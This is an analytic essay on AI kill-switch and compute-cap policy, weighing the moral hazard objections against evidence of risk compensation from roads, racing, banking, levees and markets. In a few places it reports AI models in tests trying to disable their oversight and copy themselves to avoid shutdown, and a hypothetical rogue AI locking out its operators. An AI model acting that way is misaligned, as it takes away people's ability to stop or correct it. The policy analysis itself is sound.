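Miotti suggests starting the moratorium threshold at 10^24 FLOP but gives no figure for the danger threshold. Between the two thresholds, a company would have to prove its system safe, and he admits that AI experts don't yet know how to do this. Until they do, a strict regulator would have to refuse everyone, and the danger threshold would in effect be the cap.

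A moratorium threshold that is too high lets companies build dangerous systems beneath it, and one that is too low blocks safe systems. (Miotti's text appears to reverse these two effects.) Supporters of caps disagree widely about where to set the threshold. MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would monitor training runs above 10^22 FLOP and prohibit new ones above 10^24. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals, only four of which give figures. Their prohibitions start at thresholds ranging from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP, with the highest listed under Miotti's name.

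Ten thousand chips, each performing 10^15 operations a second, would reach 10^24 FLOP in about 28 hours but would need more than three years to reach 10^27. A cap at the lower figure would be a tenth of the threshold in the European Union's AI Act, so it would forbid companies to train any new model that would cross that threshold.

Like the ceiling in Trammell's model, a cap on compute helps only if it is low enough to stop something that developers would otherwise build. A cap that is low enough today may later be too high. Miotti expects new algorithms to make systems more powerful with the same compute, so he would have MAGIC update the thresholds. A cap on training also does nothing about a dangerous model that already exists.

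Miotti also wants a kill switch for that. Governments would practise using it every few months, for instance by working with OpenAI to withdraw ChatGPT for a few minutes and timing how long this takes. He is much more critical of safeguards that companies set for themselves, such as "responsible scaling policies", under which a company tests its models for dangerous abilities as it develops them. He complains that under these policies AI is presumed safe until proven otherwise. He therefore accepts much of the critics' case against weak safeguards, but demands stronger ones in response.

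### What Clark and Lieu say about other safeguards

Supporters of compulsory kill switches often treat them as the minimum the law should require. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic and its head of policy, is more tentative. In a BBC interview in September 2026, he asked whether the law should require companies to have a kill switch and whether outsiders should be able to check it (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic's Jack Clark*). He said that society "might want to eventually pass rules around" this, and that most AI labs already have ways to shut their systems down.

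Clark wants other safeguards too. In June he told BBC Newsnight that the AI industry had a gas pedal but no brake pedal, and called for new regulations, according to MyJoyOnline. This is consistent with his later remark about pulling the plug, since a company may be able to stop its own model even if nobody can slow the industry. Constantin reports that outside testers will soon work inside Anthropic. The company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has gone further, calling for mandatory testing and a legal power to block dangerous deployments, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026).

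The only AI rule Lieu's op-ed asks for is a kill switch, although he is also drafting his testing and auditing bill. His Republican co-sponsor, Nathaniel Moran, has introduced a bill that would give developers seven days to report dangerous capabilities and safety incidents, according to an op-ed on the website of the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *AI models are escaping their cages. It’s time for a kill switch* (2026). Connor Leahy of the campaign group ControlAI called the kill-switch bill a "great step" but said that more work was needed on superintelligent AI.

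All this makes it hard to accuse the main supporters of wanting only a kill switch. But if Congress passes the kill switch and the other bills fail, the country will have only the minimum, whatever the supporters intended.

### Replies to the charge of moral hazard

One reply is that the critics' argument would also apply to fire exits, since people may be less careful when they have any safeguard. Lieu makes a similar point when he notes that factories, subways and even jet skis have kill switches, and that regulators recall contaminated food and unsafe cars.

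The comparison holds as long as the safeguard doesn't lead people to create a much bigger hazard. Fire exits let a theatre owner admit a larger crowd, which is one reason fire codes also limit the number of people in a building. Carmakers have to meet safety standards before they sell a car, so recalls aren't the only protection. These examples support a kill switch that comes with other rules much more than one that replaces them.

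Some of the bill's supporters also predict the behaviour that critics fear. Lieu writes that brakes "are what let cars go fast". Mark Beall, president of the AI Policy Network, says in the press release that developers who can shut down their agents "will ship faster, deploy into higher-stakes markets". He means this as a benefit, but someone who expects a kill switch to speed up deployment can't dismiss risk compensation.

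A second reply is that competition already makes developers reckless, so a kill switch would do little to make them less careful. Barnett and Scher say that racing makes developers less able to be careful, do safety research or notice signs of danger. Hendrycks and colleagues describe how a company in a race might spend less on information security and let a dangerous system leak.

This reply fails if developers are holding back, and Amodei and other AI executives have endorsed slowing down. But The Indian Express (2026) quotes sceptics such as the AI researcher Eli David, who claims that the talk of slowing down has "nothing to do with safety" and helps the companies cut costs and delay going public. If David is right, there is little genuine restraint for a kill switch to weaken, which strengthens the case for having one. However, a company under that much pressure may also hesitate to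 use its switch while its rivals keep going, which is a reason to give someone outside the company the power to order a stop.

Finally, a safeguard can be worth having even if people take more risk because of it, as long as the extra risk cancels out only part of the benefit. If the switch is weak, a modest increase in risk-taking can cancel out all of the benefit. For example, if a switch stops a fifth of all accidents, a 25% increase in deployments brings the number of accidents back to where it was.

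A kill switch can reduce the number of accidents and still increase the total damage if it encourages developers to build more powerful systems. Suppose it stops half of all accidents and deployments rise by 50%, so that the number of accidents falls by a quarter. If each accident also does 50% more damage, the total expected damage rises by about 13%. A switch that reduces expected damage by a quarter also leaves people worse off if lawmakers would otherwise have passed a testing law that reduced it by 40%.

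## The case against mandating such controls at all

Some opponents of compulsory kill switches don't want stricter rules in their place. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, accepts that companies may sometimes need to shut down their own systems. But in Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* he calls it "very unlikely" that the government could use the act quickly enough to deal with a cyberattack. He thinks officials are more likely to misuse it or cause unforeseen problems. Other opponents would accept compulsory testing or clearer liability, but think a kill switch would do more harm than good.

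### A false baseline of safety

Thierer expects every company to meet the legal minimum and stop there, "as opposed to competing on safety", creating "a sort of false baseline of safety". A company may now win customers by testing its models more thoroughly than its rivals do. If customers took compliance with the law as proof of safety, the extra testing would win fewer of them, and the company would have less reason to pay for it.

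His main example is drones. The United States required years of approvals and paperwork, while China was more permissive and came to dominate the market. But the American rules held the industry back because they were strict, whereas a false baseline comes from rules that are too easy to satisfy. A duty to keep a working off switch doesn't make a company wait for approval before releasing a model, so the example is a better argument against licensing.

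Darren Guccione, who runs the security company Keeper Security, agrees that a switch wouldn't make AI secure by itself. But he told ITPro that it would set a minimum standard for emergencies, and that customers could rely on controls they can check rather than vendors' promises. If so, companies might compete over whose switch works best, though someone would have to test the switches and publish the results.

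### What a weak minimum does to safety

*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) presents a mathematical model in which a weak minimum safety requirement makes AI less safe. One company builds a general-purpose AI model, then a specialist company adapts it for a particular use, such as health care or law. Each decides how much performance and safety to add. The companies share the revenue that performance and safety bring in, but each pays the full cost of what it adds. A regulator can set a safety floor for either company, which is the minimum level of safety the technology must have when that company finishes its work.

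In their simplest example, two companies split the revenue equally, each unit of safety brings in one unit of revenue, and adding an amount x of safety costs a company x². Without regulation, each company adds 0.25 units of safety, because any more would cost it more than its half of the extra revenue. The finished product therefore has a safety level of 0.5.

Now suppose the regulator sets a floor of 0.4 for the specialist alone, which is below the product's current safety level of 0.5. The developer can then add no safety, knowing that the specialist must bring the product up to 0.4 before selling it. The developer's earnings from safety rise from 0.1875 (half of 0.5, minus a cost of 0.0625) to 0.2 (half of 0.4, at no cost). The product's safety falls to 0.4, all of it provided by the specialist.

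The table applies the same formulas to other floors. Earnings are each company's share of the revenue from safety, minus what it spent on safety.

| Developer's floor | Specialist's floor | Developer adds | Specialist adds | Final safety | Developer's earnings | Specialist's earnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| None | 0.4 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.200 | 0.040 |
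| 0.4 | No higher than the developer's | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.65 | 0.165 | 0.263 |
| 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.190 | 0.110 |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

A floor on the developer alone doesn't backfire, because the developer goes first and has to reach the floor on its own. In this example, the specialist still finds it worthwhile to add 0.25 on top.

Strong floors on both companies double the safety of the product and leave both companies better off. The companies couldn't achieve this with a promise alone, because once the developer had added 0.5, the specialist would earn more by adding 0.25 than by keeping its word, and the developer would expect this. The law solves this problem by making the promise binding. Weak floors on both companies don't have the same effect, as the fourth row shows.

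Laufer and colleagues prove that some floor on the specialist backfires whenever costs have this general form and the companies would have invested in both performance and safety without regulation. They also found that backfiring still occurred when the companies could renegotiate how they share revenue.

This supports Thierer's diagnosis but not his remedy. A floor that companies already exceed can make a product less safe. Removing the weak floor brings safety back up to 0.5, but raising it and adding a floor for the developer brings safety to 1. The AI Kill Switch Act also places its duty on the developers of the most powerful systems, and in the model a floor for developers does not backfire.

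However, Laufer and colleagues treat safety as a single quantity, and a kill switch is only one part of safety. A developer could satisfy the law by building an excellent switch but cut back on testing, leaving its AI systems more dangerous. Their model can't represent this trade-off, and it doesn't include rival developers who might compete on safety. Thierer could therefore still be right about a kill-switch law, but the natural correction would be a minimum safety standard that also covers testing.

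### The switch as a target

The Washington Examiner op-ed *An 'AI kill switch' won't stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) argues that a mandate would create new dangers for critical infrastructure without solving the problem of a rogue AI. It opens with a scenario in which a rogue AI has disabled air traffic control across the United States and is trying to disable the electricity grid. The AI has also locked its operators out by changing the passwords on its own servers, so a kill switch that worked through those servers would be useless.

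CyberScoop's *The AI Kill Switch Act is repeating the Clipper Chip’s mistakes*, another op-ed, argues that the mandate could itself cause a disaster. The law would require every large developer to keep a way of forcing its systems offline. Attackers would look for that mechanism, and some would probably get control of it eventually. By then, banks, power grids and water systems may depend on AI agents, so a single break-in could disrupt many of them at once.

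The op-ed cites as a precedent the Clipper Chip, which the US National Security Agency developed in 1993 to encrypt calls and data while guaranteeing the government access. A year later, researchers found a flaw that let unauthorised people exploit that access. The author admits that the comparison has limits, because the Clipper Chip put secrecy at risk, whereas a kill switch threatens availability. A spy can read messages for years without anyone noticing, but people notice a hijacked shutdown immediately and can start to reverse it. The shutdown could still do harm before then, for example by leaving a water plant without its controls.

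A bigger weakness is that the mandate may add little to the danger of an attacker shutting down a model. A company that runs a model on servers it controls can already take the model offline, and so could anyone who broke into those controls. Lieu's bill wouldn't give officials their own switch that an attacker could steal. The extra risk would come from whatever the company built to comply, such as a faster or more centralised control.

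The objection is stronger against chips that, like Petrie's, stop when their licence runs out. A similar proposal acknowledged risks, and a 2024 news report reposted on Slashdot suggested that criminals might target the mechanism. They could stop the chips without forging a shutdown order, by blocking licence renewals for long enough.

Supporters also worry about AI that locks people out, but they see it as a reason to act early. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from AI, says in a press release from Rep. Ted Lieu's office that models in controlled tests have tried to disable their own oversight, and that some also tried to copy themselves to outside servers to avoid a shutdown. If he is right, a switch shouldn't depend on a password that the AI can change. Cutting the power would still work in the Washington Examiner's scenario, unless the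 AI had already copied itself elsewhere.

The CyberScoop article argues that Congress should wait until federal experts have finished their security standards for AI agents. Congress could then require adversarial testing, stronger security and clear rules on liability. Those requirements would amount to much more regulation than a kill switch mandate. They might prevent more accidents, but someone could still need to stop a system that had passed all its tests.

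### Who decides, and on what evidence

Klaassen and Frazier ask who would trigger a kill switch and what it would stop, and they complain that lawmakers haven't made clear when using it would be justified. The "if anyone" in their title leaves open whether anyone should have this power.

Under Rep. Ted Lieu's bill, the Secretary of Homeland Security would consult the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence before ordering a shutdown. Possible triggers include ten deaths, $100 million in damage, a loss of control, and an AI's attempt to evade a shutdown order, according to a news report republished by Lieu's office.

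This is a better answer to the question of who decides than to the question of evidence. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), which supports the bill, describes the power in two ways. MacKenzie writes in *ARI Applauds Bipartisan AI Kill Switch Act* that officials could order a shutdown after a serious incident "has occurred", while ARI's president, Brad Carson, says in the same statement that they could act when a system "poses serious risks". Officials will have good evidence if they wait for ten deaths, but they will be too late to save those ten people. They might save everyone by acting on a risk, but they would then have to rely on a prediction that the company will probably dispute.

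It can also be hard to decide what to shut down. Thousands of businesses may use the same model, so an order to stop the model would interrupt all of them, while an order to stop one agent would leave every other copy running. IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated* raises the question of who should activate the switch when a company buys software with AI built into it. The seller can access the model, but the customer's technology staff know what depends on it.

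Thierer fears that a government with this power will abuse it, especially over a technology people use to communicate. He raises free speech concerns under the First Amendment. In 2010, a proposal for an emergency "internet kill switch" failed partly because critics feared it would threaten speech and create a single point of failure.

Supporters can reply that the government already has much of this power under export law, as the Commerce Department's June order against Anthropic showed, and would keep it if Lieu's bill were rejected. According to Small Wars Journal's *America’s AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026), the law professor Alan Rozenshtein shares Lieu's complaint that no coherent framework governs how that power is used.

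The risk of abuse, then, depends largely on whether a new law would limit officials' existing power under export law or merely add to it. A statute with clear triggers would give a company a basis for a court challenge. But if officials could still use export law when those triggers weren't met, Thierer would still have good reason to worry.

### What the metaphor leaves out

The Indian Express' *What is a kill switch* (2026) points out that AI systems run in data centres across the world, with backups designed to keep them going through an outage. A kill switch would therefore have to do more than unplug one machine. Jason Rebholz, who runs the security company Evoke Security, told IT Brew that a universal switch was "near impossible to implement today" and compared it to shutting down the internet globally.

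National borders limit what such controls can achieve. Hale (2026), in *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences*, reported that the British government had rejected calls for a kill switch. According to TechRadar's *Why kill switches won’t contain AI incidents*, the government's position was that blocking models in Britain wouldn't stop people building or misusing them elsewhere. Thierer notes that American law doesn't govern Chinese systems.

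These are good objections to a switch meant to stop all AI, but Lieu's bill would only require each company to be able to stop its own systems. Mondaq's *Kill Switches In Artificial Intelligence*, a legal guide for businesses, says that nearly all AI currently runs in third-party data centres, so disconnecting users or closing a data centre would be effective. A copy on someone's own device would be much harder to stop, because the owner could disable the shutdown mechanism.

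Rep. Ted Lieu is mainly worried about models that companies keep on servers they control. *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (2026), from his office, describes an interview in which he said that advanced closed-weight models were already hacking other companies. The developer of a closed-weight model doesn't release the numerical values that make it work, so outsiders normally can't run their own copy. Lieu's bill therefore suits the danger he describes reasonably well, but it would become less useful if equally dangerous models spread to private computers.

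The metaphor can also make the machine seem solely to blame. The TechRadar article, an op-ed by an executive at the software company ThoughtSpot, discusses tests in which Anthropic's models reached real systems. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had left the test environment connected to the internet. The executive argues that an emergency shutdown power wouldn't have prevented this, and that knowing which passwords and networks each agent could reach would have helped more.

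That is true of prevention, but a shutdown could still have shortened an intrusion once someone noticed it. A mandate can also clarify human responsibility. Lieu's bill would require named companies to maintain the switch, with fines of up to $2 million a day for failing to do so. It wouldn't by itself hold anyone responsible for a badly configured test, which is a reason to keep liability for the original mistake separate from the duty to stop its effects.

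### The cost of using the switch

A hospital that uses an AI model to read scans would lose it during a shutdown, even if the dangerous agent were running somewhere else. Gary Barlet of the security company Illumio told ITPro that a shutdown could disrupt businesses' work overnight. Guccione thinks smaller companies are more exposed because they are more likely to depend on a single model.

A shutdown in the middle of a cyberattack could leave a security team without its AI tools while the attacker carried on with another model. Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, responded to the attack on his company by calling for broad access to AI for "every defender, everywhere", according to Reason.

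These costs make a threat to use the switch less believable. Suppose an incident would do $50 billion of damage if it escalated, and a shutdown would certainly prevent the damage but cost the system's users $2 billion. On those figures alone, officials should order the shutdown if they think the chance of escalation is above 4%. If people come to depend on the system so much that a shutdown would cost $20 billion, the threshold rises to 40%. Officials would rarely be that sure early in an incident, when stopping the system would do the most good.

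A developer can make the same calculation and may conclude that the government won't dare to shut down a system so many people need. Mark Beall, who supports the bill, argues that companies with off switches will deploy AI faster and in higher-stakes markets. If he is right, having the switch will make a shutdown more disruptive, and the government may be less willing to order one.

The Commerce Department's order in June cut off users around the world, which shows that a government will sometimes accept serious disruption. But the order covered only Anthropic's two newest models, and customers had had little time to build their businesses around them. Officials might hesitate much longer over a model that hospitals had used for years.

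Supporters mainly answer that a shutdown would be the last resort. Lieu's bill would let officials slow or restrict a system first, which should be less disruptive and so make the threat more believable. Customers can also limit the disruption. Guccione advises them to list the essential work that depends on AI, and Barlet suggests having a second provider ready. Brian Trzupek of the security company DigiCert recommends dividing agents into small groups, so a business can cut off one group's access without stopping the others. None of this helps if the danger comes from the model itself and every group uses it. But officials could still fine a developer for letting its switch stop working, without interrupting anyone's service.

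## Whether protection makes people take more risk: evidence from other fields

In Trammell's model, a laboratory can respond to a safeguard by taking so much extra risk that survival becomes less likely. Economists have looked for similar behaviour in drivers, bankers and investors for fifty years. Ordinary drivers seem to offset little of the benefit of a seat belt by driving less carefully, while racing drivers offset a noticeable share. Banks have sometimes become more likely to fail once their deposits were insured.

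These results are easier to compare as an "offset", the share of a protection's benefit that people cancel by taking more risk. Suppose a device would prevent 100 deaths a year if nobody changed their behaviour. If people become less careful and it prevents only 80, the offset is 20%. At 100% the device doesn't change the number of deaths, and above 100% it increases them.

### Seat belts and safer cars

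In the mid to late 1960s, the US government required new cars to have seat belts, padded instrument panels, dual brakes and steering columns that absorb the force of a crash, according to Econlib's *What the Peltzman Effect Is and Isn't*. Sam Peltzman, an economist at the University of Chicago, compared road deaths after the rules with the number he expected from earlier trends. He concluded that regulation "has not affected the highway death rate" (quoted in the Fraser Institute's *Regulation*, 2023). Fewer people died inside cars, but more died outside them, which cancelled out the gain. In *Regulation of Automobile Safety*, Peltzman (1975) attributed this to drivers taking more risks.

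Peltzman's estimate of a 100% offset depends on a forecast of what would have happened without the rules. Robertson (1977), in *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"*, pointed out that other researchers had found substantial reductions in deaths. Graham and Garber (1984), in *Evaluating the effects of automobile safety regulation*, found that Peltzman's results were sensitive to the form of his equations.

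Robertson (1981), in *Automobile safety regulations and death reductions in the United States*, studied 236,000 individual vehicles in fatal crashes. After adjusting for vehicle type and age, he found that federal standards were associated with far fewer occupant deaths per mile. Cars that met the standards also had somewhat fewer fatal collisions with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, whereas Peltzman's theory predicts more. In the abstract, Robertson puts the reduction at about 37,000 deaths. However, newer cars may have had more careful owners, so this wasn't a perfect test either.

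The spread of seat-belt laws provided a better test. New York passed the first American law in 1984, and by 1997 every state except New Hampshire had followed. *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior* (Cohen and Einav, 2003) compared belt use with road deaths in every state over this period. A belt can save someone inside a car, but it can affect people outside only by changing how the driver behaves, so if belts make drivers careless, more people outside cars should die as belt use rises.

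The table shows the percentage change in deaths per mile driven when belt use rises by 1%.

| What Cohen and Einav compared | Deaths inside cars | Deaths outside cars |
|---|---|---|
| States with more and less belt use | +0.114 | +0.158 |
| Each state with itself over time | −0.053 | −0.119 |
| Only the changes in belt use that came from new laws | −0.133 | −0.042 (indistinguishable from zero) |

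People are more likely to wear seat belts where driving is dangerous, so dangerous places have both more belt use and more deaths. This is why the first row seems to show that belts kill the people who wear them. Cohen and Einav think this is probably also why some earlier researchers found that drivers compensated for belts by driving less carefully. The last row avoids the problem by using new belt laws, which make people wear belts whether or not the roads have become more dangerous.

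The last figure's margin of error allows for a rise of up to about 0.2% in deaths outside cars. The United States then had about 35,000 deaths a year inside cars and 5,000 outside them, so a 1% rise in belt use saved about 47 people in cars and, at worst, killed about 10 others. Harm to other road users therefore offset at most about a fifth of the lives saved.

Anderson, Liang and Sabia (2022), in *Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities*, reproduced these results and added 22 years of data. They found that laws allowing police to stop a driver just for not wearing a belt reduced deaths inside cars by 5% to 9%. In most of their analyses, deaths outside cars didn't change. But when they gave populous states more weight, three of four analyses linked switching to the stricter kind of law with more deaths outside cars.

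Some economists still suspect a larger effect. Crash tests and police reports suggest that belts reduce deaths by 40% to 60%, but studies of whole states suggest about 10%. Maheshri and Winston (2026), in *Methodological Shortcomings and Opportunities in Automobile Safety Research*, think the gap is partly due to belted drivers taking more risks, but acknowledge that the two kinds of study measure different things. Careful people are also more likely to obey a belt law, so the laws may have mainly affected drivers who were unlikely to crash anyway. If belts had made drivers much more reckless, Cohen and Einav should have found more deaths among pedestrians and cyclists.

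Drivers may respond more to airbags and antilock brakes. Winston, Maheshri and Mannering (2006) used data on individual drivers and found that neither had a significant effect on collisions or injuries. They infer that drivers used the extra safety to make quicker trips, which would offset close to 100% of the safety benefit.

Car insurance leaves the driver in as much physical danger as before, but someone else pays for the damage. Cohen and Dehejia (2003), in *The Effect of Automobile Insurance and Accident Liability Laws on Traffic Fatalities*, studied the period from 1970 to 1998, when many states made insurance compulsory or reduced drivers' liability for accidents. They found that more insurance led to more deaths, and that the weaker liability laws raised deaths by about 6%. Alma Cohen also co-wrote the seat belt study, which used similar methods but found no clear sign that the physical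 protection of a belt made drivers more dangerous.

### Racing drivers

NASCAR, the American stock-car racing organisation, offers a better-controlled test than public roads. In Insurance Journal's *Auto Safety Backfires at NASCAR, Says Professor* (2007), Russell Sobel explained that researchers can watch the same drivers on the same tracks in similar weather as their cars become safer. *Safer Cars and NASCAR* (2010) quotes him illustrating the theory by asking how people would drive if their steering wheels had metal daggers sticking out of them.

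Sobel and Nesbit (2007), in *Automobile Safety Regulation and the Incentive to Drive Recklessly*, found strong evidence that NASCAR drivers drive more recklessly when their cars are safer. According to Building Speed's *NASCAR Drivers’ Risky Behavior and the Peltzman Effect* (2015), they used races from 1972 to 1993 and estimated that a 10% improvement in safety led to about 2% more reckless driving. If a safer car makes injury in a crash 10% less likely and crashes become 2% more common, injuries still fall by about 8%, so the extra crashes offset a little under a fifth of the safety gain. Writers on risk compensation often use NASCAR as their best example, but it is better evidence that the effect exists than that it is large.

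The extra crashes can also hurt people whom the new equipment doesn't protect. Pope and Tollison (2010), in *Rubbin' Is Racin'*, studied a major NASCAR safety rule on the HANS device, which restrains a driver's head and neck in a crash. They found that the rule led to more accidents on the track and more risk to spectators and pit crews. Sobel and Nesbit's data didn't cover the device's introduction, as Ross (2009) notes in *More Peltzman Effects in NASCAR*.

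The drivers themselves were still safer overall. After the driver Dale Earnhardt died in a crash in 2001, NASCAR also cushioned its track walls and improved its seats. ABC News' *Crashing Lessons From NASCAR* (2006) reported that accidents had become more common but injuries had fallen, and that nobody had died in competition since.

Formula One drivers appear to have responded more strongly. *Estimating the Offsetting Effects of Driver Behavior in Response to Safety Regulation* estimates that, from 1963 to 1973, safety changes on average left the number of driver casualties unchanged. The drivers responded most to changes that made a crash easier to survive. This matters for kill switches, which also limit harm after something has gone wrong. But few people drove in Formula One then, so a handful of crashes could have changed the result.

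### Banks with insured deposits

Under deposit insurance, a government or an industry fund promises to repay a bank's customers if the bank fails. This helps prevent panics, because customers have less reason to rush to withdraw their money, but it also gives them less reason to avoid a reckless bank. Such a bank can therefore attract deposits cheaply and make risky loans with them. Its owners keep the profits if the loans pay off, and the insurer covers much of the loss if they don't.

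Demirgüç-Kunt and Detragiache (2002), in *Does Deposit Insurance Increase Banking System Stability?*, compared 61 countries from 1980 to 1997 and found that those with explicit deposit insurance were more likely to have a banking crisis. The effect was stronger where the insurance covered more, where banks could set their own interest rates, and where legal and regulatory institutions were weak. If the insurance caused the extra crises, the added risk more than cancelled out the protection (an offset above 100%).

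A government might also introduce deposit insurance because its banks are already in trouble, which would make insurance look more dangerous than it is. *Stealing Deposits* (Calomiris and Jaremski, 2019) reduces this problem by comparing insured and uninsured banks in the same places. In the early twentieth century, several American states set up insurance schemes that covered some banks but not others. The insured banks took more risk and competed aggressively for the deposits of uninsured banks nearby. A cautious bank could lose business to a reckless one because customers no longer cared which was safer.

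*How Does Deposit Insurance Affect Bank Risk?* (Anginer, Demirgüç-Kunt and Zhu, 2014) studied banks in 96 countries before and during the global financial crisis. Banks in countries with generous insurance took more risk before the crisis, but banks in countries with insurance were safer during it. Over the whole period the harm was greater than the benefit, though good supervision reduced the harm in the calm years. A kill switch could likewise encourage risk for years and then prove useful in an emergency, so a study that covered only one of these periods would be misleading.

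Deposit insurance can also make banks more careful if it replaces a vaguer promise of rescue. Gropp and Vesala (2004), in *Deposit Insurance, Moral Hazard and Market Monitoring*, found that explicit insurance reduced risk-taking by banks in the European Union. They argue that governments had seemed likely to rescue everyone who had lent to a failing bank, and that a scheme that clearly protected only ordinary depositors gave the bank's other lenders a reason to watch it.

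### Building behind levees

A levee is an embankment that keeps a river off the land beside it. The geographer Gilbert White argued in *Human Adjustment to Floods* (1945) that much flood damage comes from people's decisions about where to build. Levees can make those decisions worse. People build more houses on the land because it now stays dry in most years, and the next flood that gets over the levee does much more damage. Researchers call this the levee effect.

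Suppose a river floods a town every ten years on average and does $10 million of damage each time, or $1 million a year. A levee then keeps out all but the largest floods, which come once a century. If nobody builds anything new, the average damage falls to $100,000 a year. If the town grows until each flood does $100 million of damage, the average returns to $1 million a year, and the growth has offset 100% of the levee's benefit. The town now goes decades without a flood, but each flood does ten times as much damage.

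Ding and colleagues (2023), in *Reversal of the Levee Effect Towards Sustainable Floodplain Management*, found that across the United States, development on flood plains sped up by 62% after levee construction, compared with 29% in the surrounding counties. This doesn't prove that the levees caused all the extra building, because officials may put levees where they expect a town to grow. Ding and colleagues also found that the effect weakened from the late 1970s, after the federal government began linking flood insurance to local limits on building.

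A levee can be worthwhile even if it leads to more flood damage, because people also get the use of the land. However, the developer who profits from a new house has usually sold it before the levee fails, so others bear the loss.

### Selling before a trading halt

Stock exchanges use circuit breakers to halt trading and give investors time to think. But investors who expect a halt may sell sooner so that they don't get stuck with their shares. Their selling pushes prices down and makes the halt more likely. Economists call this the magnet effect.

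China introduced a market-wide circuit breaker at the start of 2016. A 5% fall in the CSI 300, an index of large Chinese companies, would stop trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% fall would close the market for the day. On 4 January, the first trading day, the index fell 5%. Within a few minutes of trading resuming, the fall had reached 7%. On 7 January the market closed for the day within half an hour of opening, and regulators suspended the system that night.

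Chen, Petukhov, Wang and Xing (2024), in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, explain how a circuit breaker can make prices more volatile even if every investor behaves sensibly. In their model, optimistic investors borrow from pessimistic ones to buy more shares. Borrowing is too dangerous for investors who can't sell, so the optimists have to pay off their debts before trading stops. As the halt approaches, they sell to the pessimists, who will only buy at a lower price. These sales make prices more volatile and bring the halt closer. The circuit breaker may still limit how far prices fall in one day.

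It is hard to tell how much of China's crash the circuit breaker caused, because investors were already worried about the economy and the falling yuan. China's two triggers were also unusually close together. The American system pauses trading after falls of 7% and 13% and closes the market after a fall of 20%. In March 2020 it paused trading on four days, and prices did not reach the second trigger on any of them.

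Moral hazard and risk compensation both involve people who feel protected, whereas investors in a magnet effect rush to trade before a protective halt stops them. Similarly, an AI developer might rush to release a model if it expected officials to halt the project at a known point, or to finish a training run before a new compute cap took effect.

### Where a frontier developer falls

People generally cancel out more of a protection's benefit by taking extra risks when someone else pays for the loss. Who pays is the main difference between car insurance and seat belts. Outsiders would bear most of the loss from a large AI disaster, so in this respect a frontier developer is more like an insured bank than a driver wearing a seat belt.

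People also have to know about a protection and believe it works before they respond to it. In a French survey about pills that prevent HIV infection, up to 27% of respondents said they might stop using condoms if the pills became available. *Challenges and opportunities for oral pre-exposure prophylaxis* notes that no trial had found such a change by then. But many trial participants couldn't tell whether they had the real pill or a placebo, and nobody yet knew how well the real pill worked. *Give PrEP a chance* (Rojas Castro, Delabre and Molina, 2019) later acknowledged that a growing number of studies were reporting more sexually transmitted infections among people who took the pills.

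People don't always take more risk when they know they are protected. *Are car safety systems associated with more speeding violations* reviews mixed evidence on cyclists, who know when they are wearing a helmet. One study found that helmets had no effect on cyclists' speed, and another found that men rode faster with a helmet but women didn't. A developer knows about a kill switch it built, but how much it relies on the switch will depend on how well it thinks the switch works.

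How much people can gain from extra risk probably matters too. A commuter who drives faster saves a few minutes, but a NASCAR driver who attempts a dangerous pass may win the race. Frontier developers have much more to gain from risk than most drivers do, because they compete for customers, investors and staff, and a lead of a few months can be worth a great deal.

Supervision can reduce the extra risk-taking that protection encourages, as it did for insured banks before the financial crisis. Frontier AI developers are under some supervision. The European Union's AI Act imposes duties on them, and the US Commerce Department has already forced two models offline. But bank examiners in rich countries regularly inspect banks' books and can make banks hold more capital. Few governments can do anything similar to an AI company.

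Three of these conditions therefore point towards more risk-taking by a frontier developer, and the fourth probably does too if the developer trusts its switch. Assuming that a kill switch has as little effect on behaviour as a seat belt would be unwise. The racing and banking studies suggest an offset of between 20% and more than 100%, a range too wide to show whether a switch would do more good than harm.

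The comparison with other fields is also limited, because drivers and racing teams see many crashes and can learn roughly how much a new device protects them. ABC News counted 3,000 NASCAR crashes in five years. Nobody has comparable experience of AI disasters, so developers are more like people who live behind a levee and have never seen it fail. Developers could badly misjudge how much extra risk a kill switch or compute cap allows them to take.

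Fear can also make people careful for a short time. When Sweden switched from driving on the left to driving on the right in 1967, car-insurance claims fell by 40% for six weeks and then returned to normal, according to Building Speed. Developers who became more cautious after the Hugging Face breach might relax again as the memory faded, even without a new safeguard. Anyone measuring the effect of a kill switch introduced soon after an accident would have to separate it from the effect of fading fear.

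Road studies also average the behaviour of millions of people, whereas only a few companies develop frontier AI. One company emboldened by a kill switch could cause a disaster even if the switch did not change how the others behaved.

Developers should be less tempted to rely on a kill switch than drivers are to rely on a seat belt, because developers lose their product if they use the switch. But developers may be able to increase their risk-taking more than drivers can when protected, because a car's speed is limited.

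Most of this evidence also has little bearing on compute caps, because a cap restricts a dangerous activity instead of making it safer. A speed limit is a closer comparison than a seat belt. Cohen and Einav found that speed limits of 70 miles per hour or more were associated with about 9% more deaths inside cars and 19% more outside them, after allowing for other differences between states. They included speed limits only to get a better estimate for seat belts, so this is weak evidence about the limits themselves, but it suggests that drivers didn't fully make up for lower limits by taking other risks.

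## Whether AI developers take more risk behind a safeguard

AI companies openly plan to release more dangerous models once they have better protection. OpenAI tests what a model can do before releasing it and uses the results to decide which safeguards to add. Other frontier developers have similar policies. These policies intend for more capable models to be released behind stronger safeguards, so such a release isn't by itself evidence that safeguards make developers reckless.

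The public is worse off only if the new model adds more danger than the safeguards remove. Moral hazard is harder to detect, and could be present even if total risk fell. To detect it, we would need to know whether the developer would have been more careful if it had to pay for the damage.

### The sandbox at OpenAI

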